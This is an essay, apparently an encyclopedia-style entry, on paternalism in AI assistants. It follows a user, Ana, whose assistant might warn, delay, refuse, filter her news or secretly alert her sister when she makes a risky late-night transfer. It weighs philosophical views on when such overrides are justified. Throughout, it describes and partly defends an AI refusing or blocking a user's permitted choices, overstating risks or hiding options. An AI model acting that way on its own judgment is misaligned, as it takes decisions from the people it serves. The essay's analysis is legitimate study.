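# Paternalism and user autonomy in AI systems that override stated preferences

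## What counts as overriding a user for the user's own good

Paternalism is interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Standard examples are seat-belt laws and a doctor keeping a bad diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have mostly discussed paternalism between states and citizens, doctors and patients, or friends. Artificial intelligence (AI) assistants add another case because many now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so they can also decline tasks, slow them down or involve someone else. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, raises the questions of when a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

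In a broad sense, an AI system overrides a user when it does something other than what she asked or prevents what she chose. If Ana tells her assistant at two in the morning to move her savings into a speculative token, a digital asset whose price depends on little except what the next buyer will pay, the assistant has several options. It can warn her that she may lose everything and then make the transfer, hold the transfer until morning with a button that lets her cancel the wait, refuse, or message her sister. All of these are overrides in the broad sense, but an override need not be paternalistic. If the assistant refuses because sanctions law forbids dealing with the token's seller, its reason is unrelated to Ana's welfare.

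### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives the definition from which much of the later literature starts. One party acts paternalistically toward another when three conditions hold:

- the act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented to it;
- the party acts only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

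This definition leaves open whether paternalism is wrong. Two people can agree that an assistant treated Ana paternalistically and still disagree about whether it should have.

Consent is the easiest condition to apply. It can be missing even if nobody protests, so a message to the sister still qualifies if Ana never finds out about it. If Ana herself switched on an overnight delay in March, after an earlier scare, then she consented to the delay and the label does not apply. It is less clear whether accepting terms of service counts as consent. Daniel Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, argues that some relationships carry a standing permission, as when a student who joins a class authorises the professor to demand drafts for the student's own good. A company selling a "money coach" could say much the same about its customers. The argument seems weak for a general assistant that Ana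 uses to save herself some typing.

Read strictly, the word "only" in the welfare condition excludes acts with mixed motives. If a developer builds in a delay both to protect its customers and to avoid lawsuits, the delay would not count as paternalistic. This reading would exempt nearly every company. Dworkin himself asks whether the wording is too strong, and it seems better to count an act as paternalistic to the extent that the person's own good is the reason for it. Whether software can believe anything, or act for anyone's sake, is a separate dispute. For now, the relevant reason can be the designers'.

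Dworkin finds interference the trickiest condition, and Ana's four cases differ on whether they meet it. His clear examples are threats of force, lying, withholding information that a person has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions. A warning resembles none of these, because it leaves Ana every option and tells her something true. Yet the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts warnings as nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that affect what people choose without removing any options, and he and the economist Richard Thaler call nudging a kind of paternalism. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* makes the obvious objection that, on that usage, accurate directions to the subway are paternalistic too.

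A better reason to worry about warnings comes from George Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), which argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her capacity to recognise or weigh them. A reply, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), agrees that giving unwelcome reasons can wrong a person, but argues that the wrong lies in acting against her will. On the reply's account, the assistant does nothing wrong by warning Ana once, but it wrongs her if it gives a fifth warning after she has told it to stop. On Tsai's account, even the first warning could be paternalistic if the designers assumed that customers like Ana cannot weigh a risk.

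The delay imposes a requirement on Ana, so it meets the interference condition, but how serious the interference is depends on the details. If she can cancel the delay with one tap, the interference is slight. If the cancel button is three menus deep, the delay is in practice a refusal until nine. The token's price may also change a lot between five past two and after breakfast, which describing the delay as leaving all her options open can overlook.

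The message to the sister leaves Ana free to complete the purchase, but it takes away her control over who knows about her money, and it may change how her sister treats her long afterward. Stephanie Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, suggests that a competent adult has legitimate control over decisions about her property, her health and her close relationships, among other things. Telling the sister interferes with Ana's control over both her property and her close relationships. The response that leaves the purchase most open may therefore be the most intrusive of the four, and it would be a mistake to rank them from mild to severe.

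### Refusing and preventing

It is harder to say whether refusal counts as interference, but a pair of cases from Groll helps. Fatima loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that she may well lose her hearing within the year unless she wears earplugs. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her from going to tonight's show. In the second, she can get to the show only in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates Fatima's property rights in the first case but seems to act within his rights in the second, yet many people would still call the second paternalism.

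Groll sides with them. He holds that competent adults have a right that no one else act solely, or overridingly, for their good, and that Rob violates this right whichever keys he hides. He thinks Joel Feinberg would probably have disagreed, because Rob has not limited Fatima's liberty and so has not interfered with her. Sheintul objects that Groll's right covers too much. A colleague who buys Sam a birthday book purely to please him would infringe it, yet nobody thinks she owes him an apology. Sheintul thinks the wrong, if there is one, lies in taking over a matter that is someone else's to decide, and she counts ignoring a person's request as one way of doing that. Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* gives more everyday examples, such as a friend who refuses to drive you to the shop for cigarettes.

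Jessica Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* explains that some philosophers define paternalism by the restriction it places on a person, and others by its motive, a distrust of her ability to choose well for herself. If motive defines it, refusing Ana and locking her out of her account are the same kind of act, because both stem from the same low opinion of her judgment, but they are very different acts if restriction defines it.

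And the restriction can be slight. Rob's car was the only way to the concert, whereas Ana can probably open her bank's own app and buy the token in five minutes. The formal model in London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, allows a precise statement of the difference. Their model represents what a person manages to do and be as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for her resources, f for the way she uses them, s for the conditions of her society and c for her own characteristics, such as her health and skills. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every b that she could reach by some available choice of x and f. An assistant counts as one of her resources. If Ana has another route to the token, a refusal removes one way of reaching an outcome and leaves the outcome in Q. If she has no other route, the outcome drops out of Q.

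A refusal can override the user when the system controls the account. Suppose Ana has given her assistant sole authority to sign transfers. The money is hers, but only the assistant can move it, so a refusal looks like Rob hiding Fatima's own keys. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people work with language models over time, makes the related point that keeping the final say over whether to use an AI system's output does not by itself give a user control over the action the system implements. Ana may be free to reject anything the assistant proposes, but she still can't make a transfer it refuses to sign.

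Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. If the bank's own service opens at 9 a.m., a refusal at 2 a.m. delays Ana by seven hours, and she cannot cancel the delay. If she has not logged in to the bank herself for three years and no longer knows how, she has an alternative mainly in theory.

A refusal that Ana can easily get around barely affects her liberty. Whether it affects her autonomy seems to depend on whether she had any claim to the help. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child has no legal claim to the inheritance, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty or, on most conceptions, the child's autonomy. A free chatbot that never offered to handle money is in a similar position to the father. But a company that sold Ana an assistant for managing her savings has promised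 her help, and if the assistant ignores her instructions because it rates her judgment poorly, she can reasonably say it has taken over her decision.

### Kinds of paternalism

Hard and soft paternalists disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to interfere with a voluntary choice, meaning one made with adequate knowledge, competence and freedom from pressure. Soft paternalists accept interference only when a choice is not voluntary, or to find out whether it is. In John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, they would stop him just long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage. Hard paternalists would sometimes hold him back even if he knows. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a system that manages a person's brain data when the person wants to share some of it with a recipient the system rates as untrustworthy.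 If the person has weighed the risk and accepts it, a system that still blocks the transfer follows the hard view. A system that warns the person, offers a less invasive option and goes ahead once the person shows real understanding follows the soft view.

Weak paternalists would correct a person's mistaken means to an end but not the end itself, while strong paternalists would correct both. In Dworkin's example, a man is about to jump from a window. On the weak view, we may restrain him if he believes he will float down, but not if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Now suppose a user of an AI meal planner wants to lower his blood pressure but keeps ordering soups that he doesn't know are high in salt. If the planner replaces them without telling him, that is weak paternalism. If another user knows about the salt and prefers good dinners to a few more years of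 life, replacing his soups is strong paternalism.

The terminology is not settled. Begon notes that some writers use "soft" for helping people toward goals they have set themselves, which Dworkin calls "weak". Paternalism can be both hard and weak, though. Suppose Ana wants above all to buy a flat in two years, knows exactly how poor the token's odds are, is calm and sober, and buys the token anyway. Stopping her would be hard paternalism because her choice is voluntary, and weak paternalism because it would correct her means and not her end. One could reply that her choice cannot have been voluntary because nobody calmly defeats her own purposes, but that reasoning makes it very easy to find choices involuntary.

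Paternalism is pure when the people restricted are the people protected, as when the assistant refuses Ana, and impure when the restriction also falls on others. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. Dworkin classes it as paternalism, unlike a ban on pollution, because informed smokers consent to the risk. An AI equivalent would be a developer forbidding trading firms to build one-tap token purchases on its model. The firms would lose a product, and the rule would protect their customers, who might well have wanted that product.

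### What Ana wants

Designers who override a user often claim to be serving her real preferences, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of preference. Ana's *stated* preference is what she says she wants, which is to buy the token now. Her *revealed* preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants, but this can be ambiguous. If she has placed four such orders since the spring and cancelled every one by breakfast, she may not want the token, or she may want it and lose her nerve by morning. Her *informed* preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. If the token's issuer can stop holders from selling and Ana doesn't know this, an informed Ana would probably keep her money where it is, or risk a tenth of it.

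Stated preferences can also conflict with each other. Suppose Ana told the assistant in March never to let her touch the money set aside for her flat, and tonight she tells it the opposite. If the assistant follows the March instruction, it needs a reason beyond the fact that she gave it, because she gave tonight's instruction too. *When History Overrides Intent* examines, among other things, whether users can revise an earlier direction at all.

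*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers what motivates users from their everyday interactions. It lists paternalism among the dangers, partly because AI systems tend to state subjective judgments authoritatively, and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. If an assistant concludes that Ana is buying because she fears falling behind her friends, she should at least be able to correct that guess.

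Ana's informed preference is still supposed to be her own. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) distinguishes mistakes judged by a standard within the person's own point of view, which may include her "true" or "ideal" self, from mistakes judged by a standard wholly outside it. Ana's not knowing that the issuer can block sales matters because of what she cares about. The view that nobody should gamble with savings may be sensible, but it is not her informed preference. For a similar reason, London and Heidari tie assistance to the plans that matter to the person receiving it. They are wary of the economist's utility function, which puts every part of a life on one scale of value. Ranking Ana's options by expected wealth assumes a view of how she ought to live, even if the assistant's designers do not realize it.

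### Two senses of autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgement, and writers on AI often treat it as a capacity. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes it as the capacity to live and choose for oneself without influence or manipulation. Capacities come in degrees and can weaken. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for humanlike AI, is concerned with users whose decision-making is impaired, under pressure or at risk of being replaced, and it warns against taking their word as proof that all is well. A woman under coercion may state her decision firmly, and a user who has gradually handed her judgement over to a system may be content. The paper advises looking at how the person reached the decision: whether she had real alternatives, whether the reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed.

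Autonomy can also mean a right to decide. In *Paternalism*, Richard Arneson (1998) reports an argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad on the whole. Such a right is more like a legal status than a skill, in the way that an adult who can sign contracts does not lose that power whenever she is tired.

The two senses of autonomy can conflict. Ana may reason worse at two in the morning than at noon, so a delay could help her think, but it would still intrude on a decision that belongs to her. Always obeying her has the opposite risk. If an assistant spends a year suggesting trades in a warm voice and carries out each one as soon as she agrees, it never goes against her word, but she may slowly stop forming her own reasons. Saying only that an assistant should "respect Ana's autonomy" therefore doesn't specify what it should do.

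Suppose the assistant refuses, the token is worthless by the next morning, and Ana still has her savings. Judged by her welfare alone, the refusal only helped her. She may still be angry. She might say that the system treated her as incompetent, or that the choice was hers to make even if she made it badly. She might also say, as Dworkin allows, that being respected as an independent agent is itself part of a good life, so she did not come out ahead. Or she might just be glad she kept the money. What, besides Ana's welfare, is at stake when a system overrides her?

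## The view that a competent adult's choice settles the matter

One answer is that the decision belonged to Ana. On this view, a competent adult has authority over her own affairs, even when she decides badly. Philosophers often call this authority sovereignty. A system may tell her what it has found, but once she has decided, no one else may stop her for her own good. We can assume for now that Ana is competent and knows how risky the token is. Joel Feinberg's tests of whether a choice is voluntary matter a great deal for a real purchase at 2 a.m., but this view is easier to judge if her choice passes them.

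### Mill's two arguments

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two different arguments for leaving people alone. One is that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and cares more about how her life goes. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, so when they interfere they will probably interfere wrongly.

This argument assumes that a person is probably the best judge of her own interests, and that probability can change. The argument is stronger against a Victorian magistrate than against an assistant that has processed Ana's bank statements for six years. Suppose the assistant predicts with 90% accuracy whether she will regret a purchase within a month, while Ana's own predictions are little better than chance. Mill's argument from knowledge depends on whether any system can do this, which is an empirical question. His argument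 about who cares most is slightly harder to answer, because the company behind the assistant may care more about its fees than about Ana, though better incentives could remove that worry too.

Mill also argues that a life has value partly because it is lived in one's own way. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) quotes the passage in which Mill lists the faculties needed to choose a plan of life, including observation, judgment, discrimination and self-control. Mill says that people who let the world choose for them need only the power of imitation. He concedes that someone could be guided onto a good path without using any of the other faculties, but he doubts that this person would have as much worth as a human being as someone who did use them.

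Accurate prediction does not answer this argument. Suppose Ana tries to transfer money at 2 a.m., and the assistant blocks the transfer because it predicts that she will decide by breakfast to keep the money. Even if the prediction is right, Ana has not made that decision herself. More accurate systems would make this problem worse, because people would have reason to let them make more decisions.

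Even so, the value of individuality shows only that a person's choice counts for a lot, because other valuable things can outweigh it. One late-night purchase uses few of the faculties on Mill's list, and losing the money for the flat could leave Ana with less room to shape her life for years. To show that her choice settles the matter, a defender of the view must also claim that she has the authority to make it. Mill makes such a claim when he calls the individual sovereign over his own body and mind, but he says little about why this is so.

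### Authority over one's own good

Mill limits this sovereignty to conduct that concerns only the person herself, and Groll points out that hardly any conduct does. If Ana loses her savings, her sister may end up lending her the rent. Groll therefore sets aside the question of whom the conduct affects and asks why the other party is stepping in. His argument starts from the right that, in his view, Rob violated by hiding the car keys: nobody else may act solely, or overridingly, for a competent adult's good. From there it goes roughly like this:

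1. Anyone else who wants to act in that way needs her authorisation, which she can give explicitly or through a relationship.
2. Someone who overrides her choice for her own good without that authorisation violates her right.
3. So overriding a competent adult for her own good always wrongs her to some extent, even if it is justified on the whole.

The right is not absolute, and only competent people have it. A father does not wrong his ten-year-old daughter by keeping her home from a deafening concert. If the assistant refuses Ana's transfer because she would lose her money, it violates her right. If it refuses to make the transfer to protect her sister, the right Groll describes does not apply, although Ana may have some other complaint.

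An earlier article by Groll (2012) explains more fully what it means for a choice to settle something. Groll's example, as recounted in Van Oosterum's *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024), is a doctor who treats a patient's wish not to have an operation as one factor in deciding what would be good for the patient. The patient may well be annoyed, because his refusal should have made that question irrelevant.

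An assistant might add Ana's wishes to a welfare score, calculate that pleasing her slightly outweighs the expected loss, and buy the token. She gets what she asked for, but by Groll's reasoning the assistant has misused her instruction by treating it as evidence about her welfare. Using the same formula, it would refuse her next week if the sum were larger.

Groll leaves open why we should think adults have such a right, which is a gap in his account. The right might protect some important interest or, as a Kantian would say, rest on our capacity to set our own ends. He supports it indirectly by arguing that rival accounts rely on the same idea. For example, some philosophers say that the paternalist "substitutes" her judgment for someone else's. But if Ana's judgment prevails over the assistant's, nobody says that she has substituted hers for its. We use the word only when the assistant's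 judgment prevails, because we already think the decision is Ana's to make.

In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, Parry (2026) compares this authority to ownership, arguing that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. The London School of Economics, where Parry teaches, summarises the wrong of paternalism as a kind of trespass, committed when people try to benefit us without adequately consulting our will.

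Van Oosterum sets out the argument, drawing on Parry's earlier writing. We already accept that people can change what others are permitted to do to them. A dentist, for example, may drill your tooth only if you agree. Parry thinks we have a similar power over reasons that come from our own welfare, so when a competent person refuses a benefit, others can no longer justify providing it by saying that it would be good for her. If Ana says "don't protect me from this" and the assistant blocks the transfer anyway, the obvious justification is that blocking it is good for her, but she has already ruled that reason out.

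The comparison explains how Ana can have a complaint even though she ended up richer. She could also complain if a neighbour took her car without asking, even if he returned it washed and with a full tank. But van Oosterum objects that a reason doesn't belong to Ana just because it is about her. She owns the car because she bought it, and it is much less clear what would give her control over whether her bankruptcy counts as a reason for anything. The body is a better comparison, because nobody buys their body, but an unwanted touch can still wrong someone without harming her. This makes the power Parry proposes less strange, but he still has to show that we have it.

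### Cholbi's three powers

Cholbi argues that paternalism wrongs a person by interfering with her reasoning. The paternalist believes her own judgment is better on the matter at hand and substitutes it for the other person's. In doing so, she tries to direct the other's will and denies that person equal standing as a rational agent. Cholbi treats any insult as a consequence of this intrusion.

How serious the intrusion is depends on which of three powers it affects:

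- *recognition*, the power to see an option as worth considering at all;
- *discrimination*, the power to choose among the options one sees;
- *satisfaction*, the power to carry out what one has chosen.

Cholbi's example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult child not to drink. She could censor what the child learns for years, to keep the child ignorant of alcohol and its appeal. She could exaggerate the dangers. Or, if the child has already resolved not to drink, she could conceal an invitation to a bar. Cholbi considers the censorship worst and the concealed invitation least bad. The mother deceives the child in all three cases, so deception can't explain the difference. Whoever controls which options a person sees also shapes what that person chooses and then tries to do. The censorship also shows the most mistrust, because the mother won't even let her child think about whether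 to drink.

An assistant could do all of these things to Ana. It could filter speculative tokens out of her news so that buying one never occurs to her, or overstate the chance of fraud. If she most wants to buy the flat and is about to ruin her chances, it could stall the transfer. Ana would notice the stalled transfer within a minute, but she might never find out about the filter. A company that judged its product by the number of complaints would therefore tend to favor filtering, the kind of override Cholbi thinks is hardest to justify.

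However, refusing a transfer is not always the mildest case. If Ana has decided that she would rather gamble than own a flat, a refusal overrides her choice of ends, and Cholbi treats such hard paternalism as interference with discrimination. He even counts some offers as paternalistic. If the assistant distrusts her judgment and pays her a small bonus not to buy the token, it gives her a reason unrelated to whether the token is worth buying.

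One objection is that mistrust is sometimes accurate. If Ana does reason badly about money, treating her accordingly doesn't seem to wrong her. Cholbi replies that respecting someone's reason means deferring to it even though it can go wrong. He draws on the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of *opacity respect*: once a person meets some minimum of competence, we should not let finer judgments about her abilities affect how we treat her. Judges similarly set aside hearsay that they may privately believe. An assistant might be able to estimate how good tonight's decision is from Ana's typing, the hour and her past trades. On Cholbi's view, it should disregard that estimate unless the evidence suggests that she has fallen below the minimum.

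*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* challenges Cholbi's ranking in two ways. The first draws on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. If drinking now would ruin the life of someone fifty years older who shares little of the drinker's present psychology, allowing it starts to look like letting one person harm another, and the censorship may not be wrong. This argument has some force if Ana is emptying her pension, but little if she is spending money meant for a flat in two years, because by then she will still be almost the same person who bought the token.

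The other challenge concerns a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion that she does not need to survive. A hypnotist could interfere with recognition by blocking all her thoughts about transfusions, or with satisfaction by paralysing her so that she cannot get away. The paralysis seems at least as bad. Cholbi can answer that paralysing someone is also an assault on her body, and that his ranking covers only the paternalistic part of the wrong. That answer is fair, but real overrides rarely differ in only one respect, so the ranking will seldom be enough to decide a case.

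### Unrequested kindnesses

If acting for someone's good requires her permission, people who have done nothing wrong may count as wrongdoers, which was Sheintul's complaint about the birthday book. Groll answers that people normally give implicit permission for gifts, surprise parties and donations, and that a giver who doesn't care whether her gift is welcome does start to look objectionable. Sheintul doubts that two colleagues have given each other any such permission.

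She changes the story to show what would make the colleague's act wrong. This time Sam has said that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, and his colleague buys him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out. The colleague acts for Sam's good in both versions, but in this one she wrongs him because she ignores his request.

AI assistants often do small favours, such as adding an umbrella to Ana's packing list or holding back a newsletter until she has finished lunch. Groll's account requires implicit permission for each favour. On Sheintul's account, the assistant does wrong only if it takes over a decision that is Ana's, as it would by holding back the newsletter after she had told it to leave her newsletters alone. Sheintul's account fits these cases better. It also depends less on the beliefs of whoever does the favour, which is helpful when an AI does it.

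The drawback is that someone now has to say which decisions are Ana's, which Groll had hoped to avoid. Her own savings are an easy case, but an account she shares with her sister would be harder. Sheintul does not insist that anyone has the right she describes, only that it explains the wrong better than Groll's account does. Either way, the objection about kindnesses narrows the view but leaves Ana's complaint about the blocked transfer intact.

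### Whether Ana's welfare still counts

Anyone who holds that Ana's choice settles the matter must still account for the fact that she is about to lose her savings. Van Oosterum distinguishes two ways to do this and rejects both. Both rely on what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong those are. In Raz's example, an exhausted banker has to decide on an investment late in the day. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it is a reason for her not to act on her own assessment of it.

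On Parry's earlier version of his account, Ana's welfare can no longer justify anything once she has competently refused the help. Van Oosterum tests this with a case adapted from Richard Arneson. Tom intends to kill himself after a disappointment, perhaps missing out on a job he wanted. He is competent and not mentally ill, and he knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks it is permissible to stop him, and most readers will agree. But the obvious reason for stopping him is his own good, which his refusal rules out on Parry's account. Stopping him for the sake of his friends would not be paternalistic.

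On Parry's account, wronging Tom can't be the right thing to do, because the account excludes the only consideration that could justify it. In other cases, wronging someone can be right. If you break a promise to meet a friend because a stranger has been hit by a car, the stranger's need justifies breaking it.

The philosopher David Enoch and Groll's 2012 article offer the other answer, that welfare remains a good reason but respect for a person's autonomy forbids us to act on it. Enoch considers a friend who wants to borrow money that he will surely use to make his life worse. It isn't wrong to believe this about him, but it is wrong to refuse him for that reason when what he does with the money is his business. Van Oosterum replies with a dilemma. If autonomy always excludes welfare, we may not stop Tom. If a large enough threat to welfare can override the exclusion, autonomy is just one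 heavy consideration among others, and welfare isn't really excluded. He looks for a principled limit on the exclusion but finds every candidate arbitrary, since it is unclear why we could act to prevent death but not excruciating pain.

The charge of arbitrariness seems overstated, because many ordinary commitments have limits with vague edges. A promise to help a friend move house still binds you when you are tired, but not when you need to go to hospital. But van Oosterum is right that if there is any such limit, a competent choice doesn't settle everything.

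Parry suggested that Van Oosterum could avoid the problem by keeping the claim about trespass and dropping the claim that welfare stops counting. A walker who breaks into a locked hut in a blizzard trespasses but does the right thing, and she owes the owner a new window. Van Oosterum worries that this change would leave little to distinguish the theory from its rivals. The theory would still matter to Ana, because the company would owe her an explanation even if the assistant was right to block her transfer, and perhaps compensation if the token had tripled in value by morning.

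Van Oosterum would weigh welfare against autonomy in each case. A large loss strengthens the reason to step in, and the reason to hold back is weaker if the choice means little to the person making it. The assistant would then have to estimate how much the token matters to Ana, and she could fairly say that this is none of its business. He replies that some exercises of autonomy are more valuable than others, and that refusing blood on religious grounds deserves more deference than a whim. That may be sensible advice for a friend who faces the question once a year, but an assistant would face it with every instruction, and most of people's daily choices are not very important to them. An assistant that followed this advice could take many small decisions away from Ana, even though it would leave the major ones to her.

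### Assistants that know their users well

Many people think that paternalism is less objectionable between people who are close. Enoch's wife may hide the candy from him, but a distant colleague may not. Tsai defends this idea by pointing to the trust and mutual knowledge in close relationships. If he is right, an assistant that has handled Ana's messages for six years might seem to have earned some of the same latitude.

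In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard argue that being close to someone does not make it less wrong to interfere for her own good. They accept that interference must benefit her to be justified, and that knowing her well makes this more likely. But therapists and lawyers also know a great deal about people they are not close to, and so might a stranger with "a highly effective algorithm". Distance may even help, since they cite experiments in which people were less prone to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, when choosing for somebody else. And because a paternalistic act can damage a valuable relationship, someone close may need more evidence before acting than a stranger would.

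Bengtson and Midtgaard's best example is a woman who keeps falling for men who break her heart. She discusses this openly with a friend, who one day intercepts a message from the latest man. Bengtson and Midtgaard think she would be right to be furious, because it is her love life, however much of a mess she makes of it. The friend knew her well and meant well but did not have her permission. If the woman had once said "I wish you would stop me", the interception would be easier to defend, but that would be because she had consented. They suspect that we excuse the hidden candy because we assume that Enoch has agreed to that sort of thing.

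A single case like this refutes the claim that closeness always makes paternalism less wrong, but not the claim that it usually does. Against that weaker claim, they mostly shift the burden of proof. Groll gives relationships a larger role. He thinks partners grant each other limited authority over each other's good simply by being partners. Even that would not help the assistant much, because the partners' arrangement is mutual and Ana has not taken on the care of the assistant's good.

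An assistant that knows Ana well might also be defended on the ground that it protects her autonomy by keeping her true to her deepest values. Enoch separates living by one's own values from having the last word. When his daughter refuses to pass him the salt for the sake of his health, she denies him the last word but hardly threatens the commitments on which his life is built. The woman with the intercepted message certainly wanted the last word, and Bengtson and Midtgaard find no good reason to think that, among people who are close, living by one's values matters more.

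If this view is right, six years of data make the assistant better at predicting whether a refusal would help Ana, but they give it no authority to refuse her. Her complaint may even be stronger because of the data, since she gave the assistant access to her messages to sort out her taxes and it used them to decide which of her choices to block. She could give it that authority with a single instruction, such as "hold anything over 500 euros after midnight".

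*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) goes further and argues that paternalism by the state is in one respect better than paternalism between individuals, because general laws single people out less and so carry less risk of stigma. Part of this argument may apply to companies, although they lack a legislature's mandate to make rules for everyone. A bank that held every customer's large transfers overnight would inconvenience thousands of people who need no protection, but Ana might still prefer that to a hold placed only on hers because of what her assistant had concluded about her.

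## The view that only involuntary choices may be overridden

The case for Ana's authority over her savings assumed that she is competent and knows what she is buying. Either assumption could be false at two in the morning. Soft paternalists would therefore let the assistant check whether her choice is voluntary and stop the transfer if it is not.

Soft paternalists' standard case is Mill's damaged bridge. Mill says that if there is no time to warn a man about to cross, an officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". In Dworkin's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man speaks only Japanese, so he wouldn't understand a shouted warning. If it turns out that he knows about the damage and wants to kill himself, a soft paternalist has to let him cross.

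In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg explains why this is only a small concession. He says an involuntary choice is as alien to the person as somebody else's choice. If Ana has mistaken the token for a government bond, stopping the transfer is more like stopping a thief than overruling her. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, calls soft paternalism morally uncontroversial but often difficult to implement. An assistant has to know what makes a choice voluntary enough and whether Ana's qualifies.

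### What makes a choice involuntary

Feinberg (1986) gives the fullest account of this view in *Harm to Self*. He discusses defects that can make a choice involuntary, mainly ignorance, incapacity, pressure, and passing disturbances such as drunkenness or rage, though none of them does so in every case.

Ignorance can make a choice involuntary only if it explains the choice. If Ana doesn't know that the token's issuer can stop holders from selling, but would buy it anyway, her ignorance doesn't make the purchase involuntary. A wrong guess about the future doesn't make a choice involuntary either, since every losing bet would then be involuntary. Ana's belief that the price will rise is such a guess, but her belief that she can sell whenever she likes is a mistake about what she is buying.

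Ana might also hear about the block on sales and refuse to believe it. Feinberg imagines a pedestrian who reads the warning sign at the bridge, hears the officer shout, and dismisses both warnings as lies. Feinberg would still have the officer stop him, because the pedestrian has not chosen to fall. But he would let a scientist test wings of his own design that most of his colleagues expect to fail, since nobody knows for certain that they will. If anyone can read the block on sales in the token's code, Ana is like the pedestrian. If the assistant merely thinks the token is a bad investment, she is like the scientist and may act on her own opinion. An assistant that states facts and forecasts in the same confident tone makes it hard for her to tell which situation she is in.

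Incapacity covers young children and people too ill or confused to understand what they are doing, but not everyone who is bad with money.

Pressure is easy to recognise when a caller tells Ana that the police will freeze her account unless she buys tonight. It is harder to judge whether difficult circumstances make a choice involuntary. Feinberg describes a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, who can get out after ten if he spends a year as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with people in ordinary life, he has little choice. But if we take his imprisonment as given, he can accept voluntarily, provided nobody drugs him, threatens him or misrepresents the danger. Feinberg thinks the right background for judging whether a choice is voluntary depends on why we are asking. If Ana is buying because she is behind on her rent, that alone shouldn't make the purchase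 count as involuntary, because people short of money could then hardly make a voluntary financial decision.

Moods and tiredness do not always make a choice involuntary. Someone with a severe headache may be unfit to agree to a complicated contract but still fit to decide to take an aspirin. A man who angrily stops doing favours for someone who has wronged him may still be acting voluntarily. Ana's tiredness or excitement therefore makes her choice involuntary only if it probably changes what she would choose.

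An assistant may have no grounds to override even a plainly involuntary choice if the choice is harmless. Feinberg would let a drunk person walk home along a safe road, and an assistant should likewise let Ana reorganise her photo albums when she is drunk.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough

A perfectly voluntary choice may never occur, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary *enough*. The standard is higher when the harm is graver, more probable, or irreversible. If someone is about to put cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, you may tell him but you may not grab his arm. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, you must intervene to find out whether he knows what it is.

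The standard rises because a mistake about voluntariness does more harm in the second case, and nobody can correct it afterwards if the harm is permanent. If Ana spends 40 euros on the token, the assistant can carry out the order with a one-line warning. If she is sending all the money for her flat in a transfer that no bank can reverse, the assistant needs good evidence that she understands what she is doing.

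Although the size of the harm now affects whether the assistant may interfere, Feinberg argues that this is not hard paternalism, because the aim is still to spare people only the harms they have not really chosen to risk. He rules out raising the standard of voluntariness just because the goal doesn't seem worth the risk, since that would replace Ana's values with someone else's. If she doesn't know that she could get much the same excitement by betting a tenth of the money, the assistant should tell her, but it should accept her choice if she prefers the bigger bet.

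### What the assistant may do at 2 a.m.

Feinberg tests his standard on a patient, Roe, who asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. Roe might deny that it is harmful, say that he wants the harm, or say that the pleasure is worth it. Ana could give similar answers. If she says "I can always sell it tomorrow", the assistant can correct her and wait for a reply. If she says she wants to lose everything, the assistant can ask whether something is wrong because the answer is so odd, but it must eventually go ahead unless there is other evidence of illness or distress. If she says the token will probably go to zero and she wants the thrill anyway, the assistant should make the transfer. Feinberg uses this last kind of answer to distinguish liberals from paternalists.

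The assistant may therefore ask about anything that bears on whether the choice is voluntary, such as whether she knows that the issuer can block sales, whether anyone has told her to buy tonight, and whether she has been drinking. It shouldn't ask her to show that the bet is sensible or to prove that she is calm and competent, a requirement Feinberg calls a dubious compliment to a person's autonomy. The assistant has to weigh the evidence, including her answers.

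The assistant may wait as long as it needs to check whether the choice is voluntary. Checking whether Ana knows the facts takes a minute, while checking whether she is choosing drunk may take until morning. A fixed hold until nine is different, because nothing Ana says can end it. Delay is also worse for her than for the man at the bridge, who can still cross tomorrow at the same price. If waiting would make the choice for her, the assistant has to act on the evidence it has.

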